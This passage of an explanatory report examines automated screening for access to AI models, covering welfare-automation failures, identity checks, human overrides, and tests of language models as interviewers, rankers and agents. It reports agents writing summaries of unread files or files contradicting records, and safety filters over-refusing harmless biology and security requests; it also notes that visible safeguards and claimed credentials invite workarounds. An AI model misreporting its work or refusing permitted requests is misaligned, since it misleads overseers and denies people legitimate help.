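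Attackers can also adapt. A defendant can't change his criminal record before a bail hearing, but a criminal who works out that the software gives higher scores to two-year-old companies can buy one. Predicting applicants' honesty from statistics therefore looks like a poor way to decide who gets access to AI, at least until companies can pool many years of cases. Statistical prediction could still help with narrower questions that have plenty of data, such as which applications are probably missing a document.

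### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

Fixed rules don't need training data, but somebody has to write them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that computers were changing who held power in large public agencies. In some, frontline officials had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

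Zouridis and colleagues describe the change in three stages. At first, Dutch caseworkers often knew the applicant and decided the case personally, using computers only to type up the result. Later, they mostly entered forms and checked what the program produced. Finally, applicants filled in the form online and the program made the decision. By 2014, computers made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefit, which had just under two million claimants. They also handled about 90% of the 11 million yearly tax returns, leaving most of the rest to officials because of possible fraud. The people who design these systems have in effect become the frontline officials, although they never meet applicants.

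An engineer at an AI company could disadvantage applicants of one nationality without noticing. Many Indonesians, for example, have only one name. They could be blocked if the engineer makes "surname" a required field, or rejects any application where the name on the passport doesn't exactly match the company register, even though no policy mentions nationality and no reviewer is prejudiced. An audit of the reviewers would not find the problem, because the blocked applications would never reach them.

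Later research only partly supports the idea that discretion moves upwards. Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch study which found that officials kept some freedom to interpret cases, but the computer system hid it. Officials can also influence the result through the data they enter. A reviewer who wanted to approve a one-person company could record it as an established testing firm, and the program, applying its rules consistently, would approve it.

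Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, professions and the public, rather than simply reducing or increasing it. Frontline staff may lose choices in routine cases and gain time and information for difficult ones. The argument is mainly conceptual, with illustrative cases, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. But it fits automated intake well. An engineer decides what counts as a matching name, an outside supplier decides how closely a selfie must resemble a passport, and a manager decides which failures a person will look at. Goldsmith and Yang warn that responsibility can fragment in this way. When an applicant fails, the engineer, supplier and manager may each be able to blame another.

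### When the rule itself is wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what one bad rule can do. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010–11, and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the public inquiry by APRA, an Australian financial regulator. Software took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly across the year.

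Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was on benefits. The program would wrongly record that she had hidden income and owed money. Averaging would work for people with steady earnings, but it would produce the same error for many people with irregular earnings, who are common among welfare claimants.

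No official checked the Robodebt notices before they went out, according to *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022). The notices gave few details of the calculation, and people who disagreed had to prove that their original declarations were correct, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a call for the inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000.

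Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that its unemployment agency used from October 2013 to detect fraud. The software could spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months and then treat any difference from the worker's weekly reports as deliberate misreporting. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped using, and treated a lack of response as evidence of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. The state later reviewed about 40,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong.

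In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software selected people for investigation, but officials did much of the damage. (This scheme was separate from the child benefit described above.) The tax authority used a program to score applications by risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received the high-scoring applications without being told what had caused the scores. Under a harsh reading of the law, parents who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often for tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

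Human reviewers also apply bad rules, but they seldom all apply the same one. Suppose 300 honest applicants to an AI company use a pseudonym, and four of its 20 reviewers reject all pseudonyms. If the company assigns each application at random, those four will reject about 60 of the applicants the first time, but only two or three applicants three times in a row. If a program applies the same rule to every application, it will reject all 300 however often they apply. If several other AI companies buy the program, those companies will reject them too.

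Deleting one line of the program would help all 300 people at once, but Robodebt shows that such a fix can take years when an organisation doesn't want to hear about the mistake. The scheme continued even though tribunals repeatedly struck down income averaging in individual cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to reduce the averaged debts to zero and settled a class action, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

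Robodebt and MiDAS took money from people, whereas a refused AI applicant usually loses only an opportunity. But both schemes put the burden of proof on the person accused, and an AI company that automates refusals without giving reasons would do much the same. The company would also get fewer warnings of mistakes, because an applicant who fails an online form has less reason to complain than someone who receives a false debt notice, and may just close the page.

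### A passport and a selfie

AI companies have probably automated identity checks more than any other part of intake. The applicant photographs a document and takes a selfie, and the software checks whether the document looks genuine and whether the two faces match. Software is much better suited to this than to predicting honesty, because an identity check has a correct answer. Researchers can test the software on volunteers whose identities they already know, so they can count its mistakes even among the people it rejects.

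The US General Services Administration, which runs the federal government's shared login service, tested five commercial identity-verification products on 3,991 people. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The study found no differences between demographic groups for two of the five products. Another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often, and one worked better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than for others.

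If 9,950 honest people applied to an AI company, a rejection rate of 10.5% would stop about 1,045 of them at the first step, before anyone had considered their work. Many would get through on a second attempt with better lighting, and others would give up. The finding of equal treatment also needs some caution, because the margins are so wide that a product could reject one group a few points more often than another and still pass. The gaps in the American email experiments were only about four points.

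The choice of supplier therefore matters a lot for fairness, but a company can't tell from the average error rate which supplier is fair. It would have to test the product on its own applicants, who come from many more countries than the American volunteers and carry many more kinds of document. It could also offer a video call with staff to anyone the software rejects twice. That would cost little compared with reviewing every applicant by hand, although it might give impostors another route in. The study measured how often genuine people failed, not how often a good forgery would pass.

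### Do people correct the machine?

Companies and governments often answer worries about automation by promising that a person will make the final decision. That person can help only by overriding the software when it is wrong and accepting its decision when it is right.

When judges in one large American city overrode a risk score, 90% of them did worse than the score would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the judges' decisions with what the score would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Outcomes were missing for defendants who weren't released, so the study compared judges who released different shares of similar defendants and estimated what would have happened if a judge had released them all. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or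 about 15%.

The other 10% beat the software. They were no more experienced than their colleagues but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the software lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race and read too much into an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. A reviewer at an AI company could easily react the same way in the week after an approved user attacks a hospital.

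People may also follow advice selectively, which can bias the result even when the advice is neutral. Researchers in the Netherlands asked participants to judge teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't trust the algorithm more than the expert, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made officials more alert to discrimination. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on Virginia, where courts used a risk tool in sentencing. When judges there departed from the tool's advice, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences.

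The evidence from courts doesn't support the common fear that people will simply approve whatever the software recommends. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and about 25% when the judge had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most a modest effect on judges, and cite evidence from Virginia that the effect faded over time. But judges are independent and used to explaining their decisions, and a company reviewer with a long queue and a target to meet may be more likely to agree with the software. Michigan's experience suggests that brief human involvement helps, but not nearly enough. In more than 20,000 MiDAS cases that involved a person at some point, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong.

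A recommendation can also change how much blame a person risks by making a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A plausible explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can share the blame if it goes badly. This could be useful in AI access, where reviewers hear about their wrong approvals much more than their wrong refusals. A reviewer who would normally refuse a borderline freelancer might approve her if the software recommended it. But the same effect would make it very hard for reviewers to go against a recommendation to refuse.

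Ideally, a company would identify which of its reviewers resemble the best 10% of judges and let only them override the software. But it could check only the overrides that let somebody in, and evidence from those builds up slowly. If one in 200 of the people admitted this way meant harm, a reviewer who made 50 such approvals would have a 78% chance of never admitting an attacker, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good judgement.

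## How do language models perform as intake officers?

A risk score can use only the facts entered in a form. A language model can also read a redacted test report or ask an applicant what she meant, so it could do more of a reviewer's work. It could interview applicants and leave the decision to a person, rank or decide applications itself, or filter the requests of people who already have access. AI companies openly use models as filters, but they don't seem to have published tests of models interviewing or judging applicants for access. The evidence on those two tasks comes from recruitment and social services.

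### Interviewing applicants

The best evidence on interviewing comes from a recruitment firm in the Philippines that hires customer service staff for American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 job applications made between March and June 2025. They sent 40,103 to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide, asked its own follow-up questions and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and test and made the hiring decision.

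Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70% of those assigned to a human one, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Retention rose more than offers did, which suggests that the AI didn't just make weak candidates look better. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% had predicted that AI-led interviews would be worse.

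The AI's main advantage may be consistency. By the researchers' measure, 42% of its interviews were comprehensive, only slightly more than the recruiters' 39%. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) argue that when many people conduct the same interview in their own ways, their differences add noise to the information decision-makers receive. The AI removed some of this noise while still adapting to each applicant. They also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

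However, the experiment changed more than the interviewer. A recruiter who had conducted an interview also scored it, whereas an AI-led interview went to a recruiter who hadn't taken part and who knew that an AI had conducted it. Recruiters scored the AI-led interviews higher, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones, but then relied on them less and gave more weight to the language test. Some of the increase in offers could therefore come from recruiters judging other people's interviews more kindly than their own. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm.)

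About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical difficulties, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which reduces the time saved. Fewer surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination in the AI group (3.3%) than in the human group (6.0%). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so that result is less certain than the hiring figures.

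An AI interviewer could have noticed that the bug-bounty hunter's passport and reports had different names, and asked how she could prove that she controls the Quillfish profile. A reviewer would then have received a file that already addressed the problem. The interviewer could also ask the same question of a freelancer in Jakarta at midnight and a bank in New York, without making either wait for an appointment.

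But a security programme has to guard against applicants who lie, and the experiment didn't test whether the AI could catch them. An attacker could rehearse with a similar model, or have one suggest answers during the call. Good English was also part of the job in the Philippines, but it matters much less for a security tester. Jabarian thinks current voice AI best suits high-volume, structured roles, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. A basic defensive tier fits that description better than a tier for people who develop exploits.

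Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* points out that the choice therefore gives an employer information about the applicant. An AI company that offered the choice should probably hide each applicant's decision from reviewers, who might otherwise draw conclusions about someone who asked for a person only because she stammers and the software kept interrupting her.

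A company could test an AI interviewer on its own applicants by adapting one of the two hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025). In that experiment, all candidates completed an AI interview, but only a random group of recruiters saw the resulting reports. The hiring managers who later interviewed the candidates didn't know who had been in which group. In an access programme, a senior reviewer could take the managers' role and judge each file without knowing whether the first reviewer had seen an interview report.

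### Ranking people for scarce housing

Unlike a program with fixed rules, a language model may answer differently when given the same file twice. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this with real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who were homeless in St. Louis. The assessments included questions about their health and where they slept. For each group, the researchers showed a model pairs of households, asked which should get the scarcer, more intensive kind of housing, and combined the answers into a ranking. They then repeated the process.

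They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Compared with the model's first ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek (7B), second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3, the city's main vulnerability score | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
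| DeepSeek, the city's main vulnerability score | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Suppose an AI company had 325 plausible applicants and gave access to the top 50. If two runs had a correlation of 0.25, only about 13 applicants would make the top 50 in both, compared with about eight if the company drew names at random each time. The other 37 in each list would be there largely by luck.

Neither model closely followed existing practice. The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers had placed in intensive housing, using the previous section's measure, on which a coin toss scores 50%. For single adults, the city's main score reached 69%, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek 51–52%. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 51% and 57%. Caseworkers could place people only when suitable housing was free, so no ranking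 could have predicted their decisions very well.

The low agreement with the city's scores is weaker evidence against the models than the disagreement between runs. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't include the city's scoring rules, which researchers have criticised as biased and too simple. A company that wanted a model to apply its standards would have to provide them. But ranking the same households differently from one run to the next is a fault under any standard.

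Larger models did better on an easier task. Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 (70B), ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment, and asked about each pair ten times. Each model was fairly consistent about a given pair, but the models disagreed with each other. When the models saw only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the higher-risk household. The other seven favoured the lower-risk one, presumably because it seemed more likely to succeed. Researchers found the same disagreement among teachers and caseworkers, over whether to prioritise need or likely success. A company that chose a model without checking its priorities could take one side by accident.

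GPT-4 at first declined to choose, replying that it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the prompt until it answered. An intake system that gets such a reply should probably send the file to a person.

### Reading case notes

Deciding an application depends on reading its evidence correctly, a narrower task than ranking. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 (8B) read 6,031 notes from 100 cases at a Canadian child welfare agency and classify each one by whether a family was making progress on, or at least working on, an activity in its service plan. The model didn't decide anything about the family. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

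The model agreed with the human labels on 80% of notes from the shortest cases, but only 73% of notes from cases lasting more than about eight months. Most of the decline came from false alarms. Among notes that the researchers considered irrelevant to the plan, the model marked 27% as relevant in the shortest cases and 47% in the second-longest group.

The mistakes had recognisable causes. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to count any note about safety in general. It missed a note that a mother was in hospital on a "Form 1" because it didn't connect the term with mental health treatment. The researchers had removed names, and although people could usually work out from the context who was meant, the model accepted a note about anyone doing what the plan required of one particular parent.

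A redacted security report would create much the same problem. If it said that "the company" had approved a test of "the network", with both names blacked out, a model looking for authorisation might accept this, although the company may not have owned the network. A person could make the same mistake, but an experienced reviewer would be more likely to ask who owned the network. Some of the notes were hard for people too. In one case a caseworker had reluctantly mediated between two parents when the plan called for a professional mediator, and the researchers weren't sure whether that counted as progress.

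### Leaving an agent to find the work

A company might go further and give a model a whole queue of applications with only a vague instruction. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, November 2026) tested how models behave in roughly this position, using four sets of invented public-service files: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of local waterways. Each set contained unfinished business, such as a pending review or a gap in the records, that the model could resolve within the team's authority. Ten models went through 2,400 runs with different instructions.

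When given no specific task, the models opened the records in 97% of runs but produced a file or chose a task for themselves in only 19%. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only half, so many of the summaries described files the model hadn't read.

The researchers then tried an instruction that a busy manager might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing". Nine of the models behaved much as before, working on one of the unfinished items in about 3% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced the older Sonnet 4 for this part, worked on one in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records, for instance with a wrong budget figure. In an intake office, an agent that works through the queue but misreports what the files contain could be more harmful than one that leaves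 the queue untouched, because somebody will soon notice an untouched queue, while the misreported work looks finished.

The models could not ask questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. In a real office they could have asked, so the study probably understates how useful the models would be. A European university used the results to choose a model for advising applicants on admissions. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive of the ten, because none of the files that model wrote in the test contradicted the records or was empty boilerplate.

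### Have newer models been tested?

The two studies that used confidential case records relied on small 2024 models that could run on the researchers' own computers, because the records couldn't go to an outside company. The November study covered somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3, but didn't ask them to judge applicants. None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the St. Louis experiment with them.

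Newer models are far more capable, so the instability found in St. Louis may well be out of date, but no one should assume so without checking. An AI company could easily check by running each of last month's applications through its own model twice, once with the sections in a different order, and counting how many answers changed. Unlike the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, this test wouldn't take up reviewers' time. A model that gives inconsistent answers shouldn't be used to refuse applicants, though consistent answers wouldn't prove that the model was right.

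### How often do filters block harmless requests?

When Anthropic's classifiers detect restricted biology, an Opus model answers instead of Fable, so a user who needs Fable's greater ability doesn't get it. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions at Fable 5's launch. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't the false refusal rate.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports different results from outside testers who asked harder questions. Fable fell back to an older model on about 8% of tasks in a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

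Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 so that it could release the model for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter in August. Staff rewrote the rules that define allowed and restricted content, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to Opus fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

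The 85% is a relative cut, so its importance depends on the starting rate, which the announcement doesn't include. The new filter would stop about 30 of every 1,000 harmless medical questions if the old one stopped 200, but only three if the old one stopped 20. Anthropic also described the figure in August as a reduction in all biology fallbacks, which would include correct ones, and in September as a reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description is closer to a measure of false refusals, but neither gives the chance that a nurse with an ordinary question will be blocked today.

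Security filters also improved in September, by Anthropic's own figures, with 60% fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from a policy change rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules restricted. That still helps the users concerned, but a company could eliminate false refusals by allowing everything, so it should publish how many dangerous requests get through alongside how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful content but didn't give a rate.

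Filters can also become stricter, so any measured rate can go out of date within weeks. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the June suspension blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test by seconds0, sent Fable harmless academic questions, so every block was a mistake, and used Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that its rates apply only to the moment of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

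A model can also refuse a request without any classifier, but this seems to be a much smaller problem for harmless requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, and it places Opus 5's refusal rate among the lowest of its recent models. When a harmless request fails in 2026, the cause is therefore probably a filter around the model.

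### Should users know that a filter has acted?

Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible, Fortune (2026) reported. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so produce very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so Anthropic expected to have to block more harmless requests to keep them effective.

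This is a drawback, but the company was right to accept it. A researcher who doesn't know that a filter has weakened her results can't complain about it, and she may publish a wrong conclusion. If the block is visible, she can at least use another model or report the mistake. Claude Code users can report one with a feedback command.

### Does it matter who the user claims to be?

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with short descriptions of invented users. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user appeared to be younger, female or Asian American. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, and there seems to be no comparable published test of the models and filters in use in late 2026, so it is unclear whether the problem persists.

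OpenAI's examples with vetted and ordinary accounts illustrate that a verified identity makes a difference. An unverified claim typed into a prompt creates a dilemma. If a filter relaxes whenever a user writes "I am a toxicologist", attackers will write it too, but a filter that ignores the sentence will block real toxicologists. Anthropic's biology rules mostly avoid this dilemma by sorting requests by subject and directing professionals to a separate access programme. But a classifier learns from examples, so it could still associate a country or a style of English with danger, even if no rule mentions them.

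Outsiders could test for this far more easily than they could test human reviewers, because they would need only an ordinary account, not forged passports. They could take 500 requests close to the filter's boundary and send each one several times, with a sentence saying the user is a nurse in Ohio, with one saying the user is a nurse in Lagos, and with no added sentence. Since the requests would otherwise be identical, any consistent difference in how often they were blocked would come from the added sentence. Researchers would need permission first, because a burst of borderline biology questions could look like an attack and get the account suspended.

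### When a model writes the application

Applicants can use language models too, and this may help them more when a model reads the application than when a person does. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the option with the model-written description, and did so more often than a small group of human judges. The study didn't involve access applications or the newest models, but if the preference carries over, a model screening statements of purpose would favour applicants who had used a model to write them over equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

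*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends testing whether a system's judgement stays the same when only the writing style changes. A company could take 200 old applications, have a model rewrite each statement without adding facts, and score both versions. If the rewritten ones scored higher, the company would know that its screening model rewarded polish. A simple remedy is to have the model first extract the facts into a fixed form, and then to judge the application only on that form.

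Human readers can no longer learn much from a tailored cover letter, because anyone can now produce one in seconds with a language model. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on an online marketplace for freelance work. Before language models became common, employers there were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their letters to the job, and the tailoring was a sign of effort and ability. The paper estimates that in a market without this signal, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

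Reviewers should give a clear, specific statement of purpose much less credit than they would have in 2021, both as evidence of skill and especially as evidence of honesty. A criminal can ask a language model to describe careful defensive work at an invented hospital. Reviewers should give more weight to facts they can check, such as whether the applicant's client answers the phone.

She shouldn't mark applicants down for using a model to write their statements, though. An Indonesian firm whose awkward English might once have looked careless can now describe its work as fluently as an American one, which removes an unfair disadvantage. The statement is still useful because it records what the applicant agreed to do, and the company can compare that with how the applicant actually uses the model. If someone applies to check reported flaws in their own company's software and then spends a week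 probing an unrelated bank's systems, the company can see the mismatch regardless of who wrote the statement.
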